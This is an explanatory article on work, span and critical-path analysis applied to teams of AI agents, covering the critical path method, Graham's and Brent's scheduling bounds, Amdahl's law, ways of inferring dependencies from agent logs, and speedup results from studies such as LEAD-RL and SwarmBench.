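# Work and Span in Long AI Agent Tasks: Critical-Path Analysis

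## What are work and span, and how do they limit finishing time?

Work and span are two measures of a task that several workers share. Work is the total effort in all the steps. Span is the effort along the longest chain of steps in which each step has to wait for the one before it. Adding workers reduces each one's share of the work, but no number of workers can finish the task in less time than its span. The measures come from project planners in the 1950s, who wanted to know which jobs held up the building of a chemical plant, and from computer scientists from the 1960s onward, who wanted to know how much faster a program could run on many processors.

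Both measures apply to AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and reading the result before choosing the next. Some parts of a long task, such as building a web application, must be done in a certain order. For example, an agent cannot test code before it is written, or connect a program to a database before the database has a layout. Other parts are independent, so several agents can do them at the same time. The time a team of agents saves depends on how the task divides between these two kinds of part.

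### The dependency graph

A dependency graph shows a task as steps, with an arrow from each step to every step that needs its result. The arrows never form a loop, because a step on a loop would depend on its own result. Mathematicians call this a directed acyclic graph, or dag. Real tasks do repeat work, as when an agent tests a program, finds a fault, repairs it and tests again. A planner can handle this by giving each round its own step, or by treating the whole cycle as one step.

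Suppose a small web application is built in seven steps, with times given for a single agent. Step A, the design, takes 2 hours. Four steps can begin once A is finished: B, the database (4 hours); C, the interface between the database and the rest of the program (3 hours); D, the front end that users see (6 hours); and E, a set of tests (3 hours). Step F, integration, takes 2 hours and can begin once B, C and D are finished. Step G, testing and repair, takes 4 hours and can begin once E and F are finished.

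The work, written T1, is the time one worker would need alone, which here is 2 + 4 + 3 + 6 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 24 hours. The span, written T∞, is the length of the longest route along the arrows from A to G. The route A, B, F, G takes 12 hours, A, C, F, G takes 11, A, E, G takes 9, and A, D, F, G takes 14. The span is therefore 14 hours, and A, D, F, G is the critical path. In this common notation, T_P is the shortest possible finishing time with P workers, so T∞ is the finishing time with unlimited workers and no overhead.

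Parallelism is work divided by span, which for the web application is 24/14, or about 1.71. In *What the $#@! is Parallelism, Anyhow?*, the computer scientist Charles Leiserson describes it as both the average amount of work for each unit of time along the critical path and the largest speedup that any number of workers can give. Speedup is the time one worker takes divided by the time the team takes. Parallelism is hard to judge by eye. Leiserson shows readers a graph of 18 equal steps and invites them to guess its parallelism, suggesting 3 or 5, before working out that the answer is 2. Similarly, no team can build the web application even twice as fast as one agent, although four steps can start as soon as the design is ready. When every step needs the one before it, work and span are equal, the parallelism is 1, and a team is no faster than one agent.

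These figures describe an idealized team. The textbook chapter *Parallel Algorithms* sets out the usual assumptions for computers, which are that all processors are equally fast and that handing out the steps takes no time. The calculations here also assume that one worker does each step from start to finish without interruption. The 14-hour span also depends on how the task is divided into steps. If the front end consists of three pages that three agents could write at once, splitting D into a step for each page would shorten the span, although the application would be the same.

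### The critical path method

Listing every route is easy with seven steps but impractical with thousands. The critical path method, which Kelley and Walker (1959) described in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, avoids the need to list them all. It came out of a joint effort by the chemical company duPont, where Morgan Walker worked, and the computer maker Remington Rand Univac, where James Kelley worked. *The origins of CPM* (Kelley, Walker and Sayer, 1989) dates its beginnings to December 1956. Mosaic Projects' *A Brief History of Scheduling* credits the name to PERT, a system that a US Navy office developed for the Polaris missile program at about the same time.

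The method goes through the graph twice. The forward pass begins at hour 0 and finds the earliest time each step can start, which is when the last of the steps it needs has ended. F needs B, C and D, which can end at hours 6, 5 and 8 at the earliest, so F cannot start before hour 8. The pass finishes with G, which can end at hour 14 at the earliest, so the span is 14 hours.

The backward pass begins at hour 14 and works toward the start. It finds the latest time each step can end without delaying the whole task. This is the earliest of the latest start times among the steps that need its result. G has to start by hour 10, so E has to end by then and start by hour 7. A step's slack, which Kelley and Walker called float, is how long it can be delayed without delaying the whole task, and it equals the step's latest start minus its earliest start.

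| Step | Hours | Needs | Earliest start and end | Latest start and end | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, design | 2 | none | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0 |
| B, database | 4 | A | 2–6 | 4–8 | 2 |
| C, interface | 3 | A | 2–5 | 5–8 | 3 |
| D, front end | 6 | A | 2–8 | 2–8 | 0 |
| E, tests | 3 | A | 2–5 | 7–10 | 5 |
| F, integration | 2 | B, C, D | 8–10 | 8–10 | 0 |
| G, testing and repair | 4 | E, F | 10–14 | 10–14 | 0 |

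The steps without slack make up the critical path. Each pass processes every arrow only once, so the calculation stays fast on large graphs. Kelley and Walker reported that a 1950s computer could do it for 3,000 jobs in under ten minutes.

Slack shows where a faster step would help. Halving the time for the database saves an hour or two of effort but leaves the finishing time at 14 hours, because the database is not on the critical path. Halving the front end, D, from 6 hours to 3 reduces the span by only two hours, to 12. The route through D drops to 11 hours, but the route A, B, F, G takes 12 and becomes the critical path. The first two hours saved on D use up B's slack, so the third does not reduce the span. Any further reduction has to come from shortening B or one of A, F and G, the steps that every long route shares. When an engineer from Boeing asked, in the discussion printed with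 the 1959 paper, what happens to the critical path as a planner compresses the schedule, Walker similarly answered that more critical paths appear.

For the construction of a $10 million duPont chemical plant, a test team of six engineers drew up a graph of 393 construction jobs, only about 10% of which were critical. The computed schedule was two months shorter than the official one at no extra cost, and speeding up the critical jobs was projected to save another two months for 1% more in variable direct cost. The company kept to its ordinary schedule, so it didn't realize these savings. duPont later tried the method in practice at its Louisville works, where the average maintenance shutdown fell from 125 hours to 93. Kelley and Walker, who invented the method, attributed the drop mainly to better analysis. A reduction of a quarter is large, but this is the inventors' own before-and-after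 figure, with no comparison plant.

The real finishing time can be longer than the span from the two passes for two reasons, the first of which is that step durations vary by chance. PERT used an average duration for each job, and Kelley and Walker objected that this makes the computed times too early. Suppose two steps run side by side, each independently taking either 2 or 6 hours with equal probability, and a third step needs both. The first two steps each take 4 hours on average, but the third can't start until the slower one finishes, which takes 5 hours on average. Agents' steps also vary in length from run to run, so a span computed from average times will tend to be too short wherever chains of similar length run in parallel.

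The other is a shortage of workers, which the two passes leave out. At duPont, one schedule called for 27 mechanics when only 8 were available, and fitting the jobs to 8 people lengthened the critical path by about 20%. A shortage can also delay the web application, even though B has 2 hours of slack and C has 3. If one agent has to do both while another writes the front end, B and C take 7 hours in total, but integration is planned to start 6 hours after the design ends, so F starts an hour late.

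### Bounds for a team of a given size

With P workers, two lower bounds hold together. P workers can do at most P hours of work in each hour, so

T_P ≥ T1/P.

And the longest chain takes as long as it takes, however many people stand by, so

T_P ≥ T∞.

Leiserson named these the Work Law and the Span Law. The work bound is higher until the number of workers reaches the parallelism, and beyond that the span bound is higher. The web application has a parallelism of 1.71, so the span bound is already higher with two workers, at 14 hours compared with a work bound of 12.

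Two workers cannot finish in even 14 hours. Only one of them can work during the design and during the final testing and repair, which together take 6 hours. The remaining five steps contain 18 hours of work, which two workers need at least 9 hours to finish, so no schedule can take less than 15 hours. One schedule takes exactly 15. After the design, the first worker writes the front end (hours 2 to 8) and then the tests (8 to 11), while the second does the database (2 to 6), the interface (6 to 9) and the integration (9 to 11). Testing and repair then runs from hour 11 to hour 15.

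A worse order costs hours. Suppose the two workers start with the database and the interface, and the one who finishes first, at hour 5, goes on to the tests. Nobody starts the front end until hour 6. Integration then has to wait until hour 12, and the application is ready at hour 18. (If the worker who comes free at hour 5 picks the front end instead of the tests, the total is 17.)

There is a limit to how much damage a bad order can do, as long as the team follows one rule: no worker stays idle while a step is ready, meaning that every step it needs has ended. Computer scientists call a schedule that follows this rule greedy. Every greedy schedule meets the bound

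T_P ≤ (T1 − T∞)/P + T∞,

where T_P can stand for the time of that schedule as well as for the best time, since the best can only be shorter. For two workers on the web application the bound is 10/2 + 14 = 19 hours.

The proof uses an idea from Graham's *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (1966), which is to trace a chain of steps backward through the completed schedule. The chain's final step is the one that ended last. Before it comes its prerequisite that ended last, and so on back to a step with no prerequisites. During any gap between consecutive steps in the chain, the later step was ready and waited only because all the workers were busy, since an idle worker would have taken it. The same is true of any wait before the first step. So at every moment of the run, either a step of the chain is in progress or all P workers are busy on steps outside the chain.

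Let L be the length of the chain in hours. The steps outside it contain T1 − L hours of work, so the periods when all P workers are busy on those steps last at most (T1 − L)/P hours in total. The whole run therefore takes at most L + (T1 − L)/P hours. This expression never gets smaller as L grows, and L is at most the span T∞, the length of the longest chain, so replacing L with T∞ gives the bound.

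In the 18-hour schedule, the chain is A, D, F, G, which takes 14 hours. For the other 4 hours, the front end waited because both workers were busy. The schedule would reach 19 hours only if all 10 hours of work outside the chain were done during such waits, but 2 of the 3 hours of tests ran alongside the front end.

Three agents can finish the web application in 14 hours if one writes the front end, another builds the database, and the third does the interface followed by the tests. A fourth agent would not shorten this. Even the third is poor value if an idle agent costs as much as a busy one. Two agents working for 15 hours use 30 agent-hours, while three working for 14 hours use 42, so adding the third saves one hour but uses 12 more agent-hours.

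Kim (2011), in *Speedup Versus Efficiency in Parallel Systems*, presents a result by Derek Eager, John Zahorjan and Edward Lazowska on the trade-off between speedup and efficiency. If A is the parallelism, a greedy team of P workers gets a speedup of at least PA/(P + A − 1), which restates the upper bound on time. A team's efficiency (its speedup divided by the number of workers) and the fraction it reaches of the largest possible speedup therefore always add up to more than 1, so a team cannot have both very low efficiency and a speedup far below the maximum.

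### Where the bounds came from

Graham's bound implies that a greedy schedule, however badly it orders the steps, never takes more than 2 − 1/P times as long as the best one, and this limit cannot be lowered. In one of his examples, three processors finish seven tasks in 5 units of time with one priority list and in 3 with another, a ratio of 5/3, which matches the formula for P = 3. He also showed that when workers take steps from a fixed list, adding a worker, shortening the steps or removing some of the arrows can each make the whole run longer, because the change alters the order in which steps get picked up. A new list can always undo the slowdown from an extra worker, so the best possible time T_P never rises with P. Graham returned to the subject in *Bounds on Multiprocessing Timing Anomalies* (1969).

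Leiserson notes that finding the best order is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every large graph. Graham considered a shortcut in which a free worker takes the ready step that starts the longest remaining chain. For the web application, this rule puts the front end first, then the database, the interface and the tests, and it gives the 15-hour schedule. But Graham found that in the worst case, the rule does not come nearly as close to the best time as one would hope.

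Richard Brent (1974), in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, gave a shorter derivation of the same upper bound for steps that each take one unit of time. If a calculation of q operations takes t rounds with enough processors, then with only p processors a round of s operations takes s/p units, rounded up, which is at most (s + p − 1)/p. Adding this up over all the rounds gives a total of at most t + (q − t)/p. This is the upper bound, since q is the work and t can be as small as the span. Brent's argument covers one particular schedule, in which every round ends before the next begins, while Graham's chain argument covers every greedy schedule and steps of any length.

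Neither result settles how a team should share out steps when the graph is still growing. *Scheduling Multithreaded Computations by Work Stealing* (Blumofe and Leiserson, 1999) addresses this problem for programs that create new steps as they run. Under work stealing, each processor keeps its own list of waiting work, and a processor that runs out takes some from another, chosen at random. Blumofe and Leiserson proved that, for a broad class of well-structured programs, the expected finishing time is at most T1/P plus a constant times T∞. The scheduler needs no information about steps that do not exist yet. An agent is in a similar situation when it can find out what a task involves only by working on it.

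The theory also describes real machines fairly well. In *Cilk*, a paper on a work-stealing system for parallel programs, Blumofe, Joerg and colleagues found that work and critical path accurately modeled the performance of real and synthetic applications. The version taught today has changed little. In *The Work-Span Cost Model*, Westrick (2025) gives students the simpler bound T1/P + T∞ and suggests the speedup it implies as a decent estimate of what a greedy scheduler will deliver. Since T1/P and T∞ are both lower bounds on finishing time, their sum is at most twice the best possible time.

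### Amdahl's law

A better-known formula leaves out the graph altogether. Amdahl's law divides the work into a serial share s, which only one worker at a time can do, and a remainder that any number of workers can split evenly. The speedup with P workers is then

1/(s + (1 − s)/P),

and as P grows it approaches 1/s. If 10% of the work is serial, as in an example from the University of Washington's *Parallel Algorithm Analysis*, no team can be more than 10 times as fast as one worker. The law takes the size of the task as fixed. The same course notes point out that people with more processors often take on larger problems, in which the parallel part may grow much faster than the serial part, so that the serial share shrinks.

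The law goes back to the computer designer Gene Amdahl (1967), whose short paper contains no equation. Amdahl observed that about 40% of the instructions in programs of the day were "data management housekeeping", which seemed inherently sequential. He thought a special-purpose system might halve this share but was unlikely to cut it to a third. That would leave roughly a fifth to a seventh of the work sequential, so the system could run at most five to seven times as fast as a sequential one.

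The formula implicitly assumes that the serial part never overlaps the parallel part, so one worker does the serial steps while the others wait, and the team splits the remaining work before or after. Amdahl had considered overlap, and wrote that the limit of five to seven would hold even if a separate processor did the housekeeping. Overlap is normal in most dependency graphs. For example, one agent can write the front end while others build the database and the interface.

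This makes it hard to say what s is for the web application. Strictly, only the design and the final testing exclude all other work. They take 6 of the 24 hours, so s is 0.25 and the law gives a maximum speedup of 4. The true limit is 1.71. The formula assumes that any number of agents could divide the other 18 hours, but the front end and the integration take 8 of those hours and must be done one after the other. One could instead count the whole critical path as serial, so that s is 14/24. This gives the correct limit but overestimates the finishing time for small teams. For two workers, the formula gives 19 hours, although they can finish in 15. In this form, Amdahl's law is the same as the upper bound for greedy schedules, because that bound covers the worst case, in which nothing runs alongside the critical path.

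| Workers | Work ÷ workers | Span | Best possible time | Upper bound, or Amdahl with s = 14/24 | Amdahl with s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 14 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 14 | 14 | 17.3 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 14 | 14 | 16.5 | 10.5 |

Gunther (2011), in *A Note on Parallel Algorithmic Speedup Bounds*, found the same gap in Leiserson's graph of 18 steps. Four of the steps must run alone, which gives a serial share of 4/18 and an Amdahl limit on speedup of 4.5. But the critical path has nine steps, so the real limit is 2. A serial share quoted for a team of agents therefore means little unless we know how it was calculated. A share based on the steps that must run alone can make large teams look too fast, and a share based on the critical path can make small teams look too slow.

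## How are work and span measured in an agent's run?

The web application's span of 14 hours comes from a graph that a planner drew by hand, with a time beside every step. An agent's run leaves only a log of its actions and their results, in the order they happened. *AgentTrails* (2026), which describes a tool for turning such logs into graphs, notes that they rarely record which step depended on which. Work is easy to calculate from a log because it is the sum of all the steps. To find the span, an analyst also has to work out the dependencies and choose a unit for the length of a step. The span also depends on which graph the analyst uses, because one task can have several.

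### Planned, executed and least constrained graphs

A planned graph sets out the steps before the work starts. An orchestrator (an agent that splits a task, hands out the parts and combines the results) can use it to decide when to start each subagent, which does one part in its own context. In UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of course slides, the plan lists each step's prerequisites and the files it will write, and one line of code picks out the steps whose prerequisites are complete. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) plans the repair of a software bug in six rounds. Two searches run in parallel, as do two file reads, and later two alternative patches run alongside a documentation update. These six rounds are a forecast, because the paper proposes a design and leaves the experiments to later work.

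The executed graph contains what the agents did, including failed attempts and unplanned checks. The least constrained graph contains only the dependencies the task needs to succeed. Suppose one agent builds the whole web application and its log lists the seven steps one after another, in alphabetical order. Treating that order as a chain of dependencies gives a span of 24 hours and a parallelism of 1, even though the database, the interface, the front end and the tests depended only on the design.

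A successful run's span is an upper bound on the task's shortest possible span, because the run shows that its steps, in the order taken, are enough to solve the task. The shortest span may be much lower, since another agent might need fewer steps or do in parallel what this one did in sequence. A failed run gives no upper bound. The bound from a successful run holds only if the analyst has found every real dependency. If one is missing, the graph can show steps running in parallel that would have failed if run that way.

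*De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of five commands that set up a cloud server. The agent creates the private network first, then a virtual switch and a security group in either order. Setting the group's access rules requires the group, and starting the server requires both the switch and the rules. Every log lists five commands in a row, but the longest chain of dependent commands has four.

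An engineer who has set up servers before could draw that graph in advance. In many agent tasks, though, finished steps reveal new ones. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, describe a run on a question about an unnamed cricket match. The orchestrator narrowed the clues to five candidate matches, then sent five subagents to check one scorecard each. The five checks were independent, but nobody could have drawn them in the graph before the orchestrator named the matches. *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) models a run as a growing graph in which a scheduler can start only the steps that are ready. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, point out that the true graph is known only when the run is over, so an orchestrator has to predict where the task will split into separate pieces.

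### Finding the real dependencies

The usual test compares what two steps read and what they write. Let R_A and W_A be the files and other resources that step A reads and writes, and R_B and W_B the same for step B. The steps are independent if

W_A ∩ (R_B ∪ W_B) = ∅ and W_B ∩ (R_A ∪ W_A) = ∅,

meaning that neither step writes anything that the other reads or writes. In an example from UT Austin, an agent that repairs the parser and an agent that edits the documentation pass the test. An agent that writes the program's interface file and one that reads this file in order to write tests for it do not.

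Suppose step A comes before step B in the log. If B reads what A wrote, B has to wait for A. If B overwrites a file that A reads, running B early would give A the wrong version. If both write the same file, their order determines which version survives. These last two conflicts arise only because the agents share one copy of the file, so giving each agent its own copy removes them, at least until someone has to merge the copies. Two steps that only read a file can run in either order, but *FAOPs* (2026), which sets out rules for reordering agents' steps, adds that both must see the same version, since something outside the run could change the file between the reads.

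The sets of reads and writes can be hard to get because a shell command doesn't list the files it will open. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs some of an agent's tool calls early, so it must determine which calls are safe to move. It traces every file that a command and its child processes read or write, along with every failed attempt to find a file. The failures matter because a program that finds no settings file may behave differently once another step has created one. In one run, an agent building a clone of the chat program Slack made six consecutive calls that formed a chain of six in the log, but the traced reads and writes reduced it to a chain of four. Not every run has this much hidden parallelism. *SPORK* (2026) reports that 15–25% of tool calls in two benchmarks could run alongside the previous one.

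Tracing files misses some dependencies. A test of a running web server depends on the restart that loaded the new code, even if the test opens none of the changed files. Yu and colleagues handle this by recording which version of the code the server has loaded. When a call touches something their system can't trace, such as a remote service, the system leaves the call in its original place. Two agents can also depend on each other through an assumption that no file contains, such as a data format that neither has settled yet.

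A dependency can also pass through the agent's reasoning. An agent may open a file because the error message from an earlier command mentioned it. Opening the file requires nothing that the command wrote, so the test counts the two steps as independent, but without the message the agent would not have known which file to open. Computer scientists call this a control dependence, and *FAOPs* leaves it out of its graph, which covers only data. The chain of four calls in the Slack example is likewise the span for an agent that already knew which six calls to make. A real agent can achieve that span only by guessing later calls before the earlier results arrive.

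Yuan and colleagues offer a definition that also covers reasoning. A step depends on an earlier one if deleting the earlier one from the agent's history would lower the expected value of the later action by more than a set threshold. This is closer to what dependence means, but logs don't include an action's expected value, so in practice a model has to estimate it. The definition also misses dependencies when two earlier steps supplied the same fact, because deleting either one alone doesn't lower the expected value.

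Another approach is to ask a language model which rounds contributed to the answer. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mark the rounds in question-answering runs that produced something a later round used to reach the answer. They then removed rounds whose results did not contribute, such as failed searches. In the 1,334 runs that at least one of their edits changed, this cut the average length from 11.77 messages to 9.63. Merging rounds that had the same inputs and fed the same later round reduced it further to 9.22. A model trained on the runs with the noncontributing rounds removed answered 50.04% of test questions correctly, compared with 48.35% for one trained on the original runs, which suggests that the removed rounds were mostly unnecessary. However, the annotation is far from exact.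 When two other models repeated it, their agreement with GPT-5.4 on which rounds to keep was 0.865 and 0.727, where 1 is perfect agreement.

If a log records no reads or writes, an analyst has to assume which steps depend on which. The most cautious assumption is that every step used every earlier step. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for repairing failed runs, models runs this way, which makes sense when changing one step means redoing everything after it. But the assumption is useless for measuring span, because it makes span equal to work in every run. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) therefore labels each dependency as observed in the log, declared by extra logging, or inferred from an assumption. With n steps, the cautious assumption produces n(n − 1)/2 dependencies. In six collections of agent runs, the median run had only 0.1% to 1.8% as many observed dependencies.

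The number of arrows is a poor guide to span, so having few arrows does not necessarily mean a run has much parallelism. A chain in which each step needs only the one before it has n − 1 arrows, which for 100 steps is 2% of the cautious total, yet it has no parallelism. Zhao also cautions that an observed arrow shows only that two steps touched the same thing. For one collection of database tasks, Zhao could not tell from the log which earlier read a write had relied on, and so linked each write to all earlier reads. No large collection of agent runs includes the true dependencies needed to check such rules.

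An analyst who has several successful runs of the same task can compare the order of their steps. If some agents created the switch before the security group and others did the reverse, neither step depends on the other. Li and colleagues built a statistical method on this idea. It can fail if every agent happened to work in the same order, because the order may then reflect habit rather than a real dependency. A missing dependency can crash the run by letting a step start too early, while a false one only makes agents wait unnecessarily. Li and colleagues therefore keep a dependency in the graph even when its estimated probability is only one in three. This is sensible for running the task again, but it tends to make the measured span too long.

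### The choice of unit

Even with the right graph, the critical path depends on how an analyst measures the length of a step. Suppose a task has three parallel branches. An agent searches 30 files in the first, writes a long program module in the second, and runs a slow test suite three times in the third.

| Branch | Human hours | Tokens written | Tool calls | Minutes on the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
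| Searching files | 1 | 6,000 | 30 | 5 |
| Writing the module | 5 | 40,000 | 4 | 12 |
| Running the tests | 0.5 | 1,000 | 3 | 30 |
| Work ÷ span | 1.30 | 1.18 | 1.23 | 1.57 |

The critical path is the search when measured in tool calls, the module when measured in human hours or tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and the tests when measured in minutes. Someone who wants the result sooner should speed up the tests, although they account for only 3 of the 37 tool calls.

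Tool calls are the easiest unit to count, but they vary widely in length. Yu and colleagues examined 212 runs on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long programming tasks. The average run made 266 tool calls and spent 9,315 seconds waiting for them, or about 35 seconds per call. Only 31 of those calls lasted 30 seconds or more. Counting calls gives each of these long calls the same weight as a file read that takes a fraction of a second.

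A count of calls also leaves out the time the model spends generating text. On SWE-Marathon, tools took between 3.6% and 74% of the total time, depending on the task. *SPORK* reports that tools took 16% of the time on database tasks, 19% on general questions that require web searches, and 37% on questions that require more browsing. On most of these tasks, the model spends longer generating text than the tools take to run, so a faster model could shorten the run more than a faster tool.

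Tokens measure cost well but time less well, because a model reads a long input far faster than it writes an output of the same length, and a slow test uses almost no tokens while it runs. Human hours, meaning the time a skilled person would need, stay the same when a new model comes out, so they suit comparisons of task size. But agents don't speed up every step equally. An agent may write in minutes a module that would take a person five hours, while a test suite takes just as long whoever starts it. As models get faster, the critical path in seconds therefore tends to move toward steps that wait for machines, even if the critical path in human hours doesn't change.

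### Critical steps

For teams with an orchestrator, Wu and colleagues use a measure that avoids tracing dependencies altogether. They took the idea from the report on Kimi K2.5, an earlier model trained to direct teams of agents. Let N_M be the number of tool calls the orchestrator makes, counting each launch of a batch of subagents as one call. Let N_g,i be the number of tool calls by subagent i in batch g, leaving out the call that delivers its report. The sequential-equivalent cost is the total number of steps:

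C_seq = N_M + Σ_g Σ_i N_g,i

The critical-path cost counts only the longest-running subagent in each batch, because the orchestrator waits for the whole batch before it continues:

C_crit = N_M + Σ_g max_i N_g,i

This second quantity is the number of critical steps. The idealized speedup is C_seq divided by C_crit.

Suppose an orchestrator takes 12 steps and starts two batches of subagents. The subagents in the first batch take 10, 14 and 9 steps, and those in the second take 6 and 20. The total is 12 + 33 + 26 = 71 steps. The critical steps are 12 + 14 + 20 = 46, so the idealized speedup is 71/46, or 1.54. If the orchestrator had split the second batch evenly, with 13 steps for each subagent, the total would be the same, but the critical steps would fall to 39 and the speedup would rise to 1.82. Adding a third subagent to the original second batch would not shorten the run unless it took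 over some of the 20 steps from the longest subagent.

Critical steps measure the span of the run as the orchestrator organized it, which can be longer than the dependencies between its tasks require. Suppose the 20-step subagent needed only the 9-step subagent's report, and the orchestrator could have acted on that report at once. If it had not waited for the rest of the first batch, the run's span would have been 41 steps instead of 46. The measure also treats all tool calls as equally long, and Wu and colleagues state that their speedup does not measure clock time.

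Another weakness of the ratio is that redundant work raises it. If the orchestrator in the example sends two more subagents to repeat the 14-step search in the first batch, the total rises to 99 steps while the critical steps stay at 46. The idealized speedup rises from 1.54 to 2.15, but the run finishes no sooner.

Some repetition is hard to avoid when agents work in parallel. *SquidAgent* (2026) points out that a lone agent explores a task once and reuses what it learns, while parallel workers each have to rediscover the same conventions before doing useful work. Suppose each of the five subagents in the original example spends 3 of its steps on the same exploration. A lone agent would explore only once, saving 12 steps and finishing in 59. The team's speedup over that agent is 59/46, or 1.28, rather than 1.54. Measured in steps, the idealized speedup equals the real one only if a lone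 agent would have needed as many steps as the whole team took.

### LEAD-RL

Wu and colleagues used these measures to evaluate LEAD-RL, a method for training an orchestrator and its subagents together. The simple method of rewarding every agent when the final answer is right gives credit to a subagent that sent back a misleading report if the orchestrator found the answer anyway. It also penalizes a subagent that found good evidence if the orchestrator ignored it.

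In LEAD-RL, the team attempts each question four times. Each attempt gets a score A, which is positive if it did better than the average of the four and negative if it did worse. The orchestrator learns from A directly. A separate model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, labels each subagent's report helpful, neutral or harmful by checking it against the reference answer and the evidence the subagent collected. The signal for a subagent with a helpful report is based on max(A, 0), so it never loses credit when the team fails. For a harmful report the signal is based on min(A, 0), so the subagent never gains credit when the team succeeds. For a neutral report it is based on A itself. The reward contains no term for steps, tokens or speed.

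The main comparison used BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. All three variants of reinforcement learning (training by reward) started from the same model, already trained on example runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Critical steps per question | Idealized speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.50% | 403.37 | 1.35 |
| Orchestrator only | 70.39% | 421.76 | 1.42 |
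| Joint, shared credit | 71.00% | 323.30 | 1.39 |
| LEAD-RL | 73.49% | 244.22 | 1.71 |

LEAD-RL was 2.49 percentage points more accurate than joint training with shared credit, and its critical path was 24.5% shorter. But shared credit had made the model less accurate than it was at the start, and LEAD-RL was only about one point more accurate than the starting model. Its more impressive result is the critical path, which was 39.5% shorter than the starting model's.

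Multiplying each critical path by its speedup gives a rough total of 449 steps for shared credit and 418 for LEAD-RL. The total fell by only about 7%, so most of the reduction in the critical path seems to have come from running more of the work side by side. (These are products of averages, so they are only approximate.)

The idealized speedup can be misleading. Training the orchestrator alone raised it from 1.35 to 1.42, but the critical path got longer and accuracy fell. It can also mislead when comparing models. Qwen3.8-Max and an untrained Ling-3-Flash, the base model for the LEAD-RL version in the table, had almost the same idealized speedup in the same setup, at 1.67 and 1.69. But Qwen3.8-Max took 159 critical steps per question and answered 72.3% correctly, while Ling-3-Flash took 251 and answered 58.0% correctly. Wu and colleagues also ran these models without subagents but did not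 report the step counts for those runs, so the real speedup over a single agent is unknown.

It is also uncertain why LEAD-RL shortens the critical path. The judge called 9.87% of reports harmful under LEAD-RL, compared with 13.84% under shared credit. Wu and colleagues suggest that more reliable reports spare the team some corrective searches, but they did not measure this directly. The effect may not last through longer training, because after about 50 updates the critical path began to grow faster without a lasting gain in accuracy.

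### Agents running at once and time saved

In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead measured parallelism by elapsed time. Their benchmark has 400 problems in eight tasks, which include downloading batches of files, finding the causes of software failures and filling in tables from web searches. They tested ten models as orchestrators, all choosing subagents from the same pool of six smaller models. The orchestrators could not use tools or answer the problems themselves, so their results depended on how well they delegated.

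The benchmark's parallelism rate is the average number of subagents running at once, counting only the time when at least one is running. Its parallelism gain measures how much time is saved by running calls in parallel, and equals the total time of all model and tool calls divided by the time the run took. Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate, but Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a slightly lower rate than Kimi K2.5 and a gain at least as high.

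The two measures can differ. Suppose an orchestrator works alone for 30 minutes in total, and four subagents run in parallel for 10 minutes. The rate is 4 because it excludes the 30 minutes when no subagent is running. All the calls would take 30 + 40 = 70 minutes if run one after another, and the run takes 40 minutes, so the gain is only 70 / 40 = 1.75.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the time saved depends on whether the orchestrator avoids needless waiting and repeated work. Their gain accounts for the waiting but not the repetition, because duplicated calls add to the total time just as useful ones do. If two of the four subagents repeat the other two's work, the gain is still 1.75. But a single agent could do the useful work in 50 minutes, so the real speedup is 50/40, or 1.25.

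## How much faster do teams of agents finish?

Researchers measure speedups by running the same task with a team and with a single agent, and the results vary widely. On small programming projects, some teams were more than twice as fast as one agent, and others were slower. On wide web searches, the developer of one system reports speedups of 3 to 4.5 times.

### Teams with assigned work

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, designed three programming projects whose dependency graphs they knew in advance: a library of math utilities, an analysis of sales data, and a library for drawing vector graphics. Each project had 20 subtasks, each to write one Python function in its own file, with a full specification and ready-made tests.

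Each project had three versions. In the highly parallel version, two subtasks formed a chain and the other 18 were free, meaning that they didn't depend on any other subtask and no other subtask depended on them. The mixed version had a chain of ten and ten free subtasks, and the highly serial version had a chain of 16 and four free ones. In the math library's chain, for example, the variance function used the mean function, which used the function that sums a list.

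The teams had one to five agents, all running the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2), and each combination ran five times. The agents worked in rounds. In each round, every agent received the current list of subtasks and wrote one reply, which could edit files, run tests or mark subtasks as complete. A run ended when the agents had marked all 20 subtasks as complete, whether or not the tests passed.

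In the first experiment, a program assigned every subtask before the run began and gave the whole chain to one agent. As expected, teams gained most on the highly parallel projects, less on the mixed ones, and almost nothing on the highly serial ones. The typical speedup on the highly parallel projects was 2.19, significantly below the curve predicted by Amdahl's law. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of this shortfall, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's speedup was not significantly below the curve. On the highly serial projects, teams averaged a speedup of 1.13 and used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent, because agents with nothing to do kept reading updates and sending messages.

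### Amdahl's curve and the graph's own limit

Mieczkowski and colleagues set the serial share in Amdahl's formula to the chain's fraction of the 20 subtasks, which is 10%, 50% or 80%. The formula assumes that nothing else runs during the serial part, but in these projects other agents can do the free subtasks while one agent works through the chain. If all the subtasks in a mixed project take equally long, two agents can finish it in half the time one agent would need, with one doing the chain of ten and the other the ten free subtasks. That is a speedup of 2, while Amdahl's formula gives 1.33.

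The table compares the formula with the best speedup each graph allows, assuming equal subtasks and no overhead.

| Agents | Highly parallel: formula | Highly parallel: graph | Mixed: formula | Mixed: graph | Highly serial: formula | Highly serial: graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.86 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
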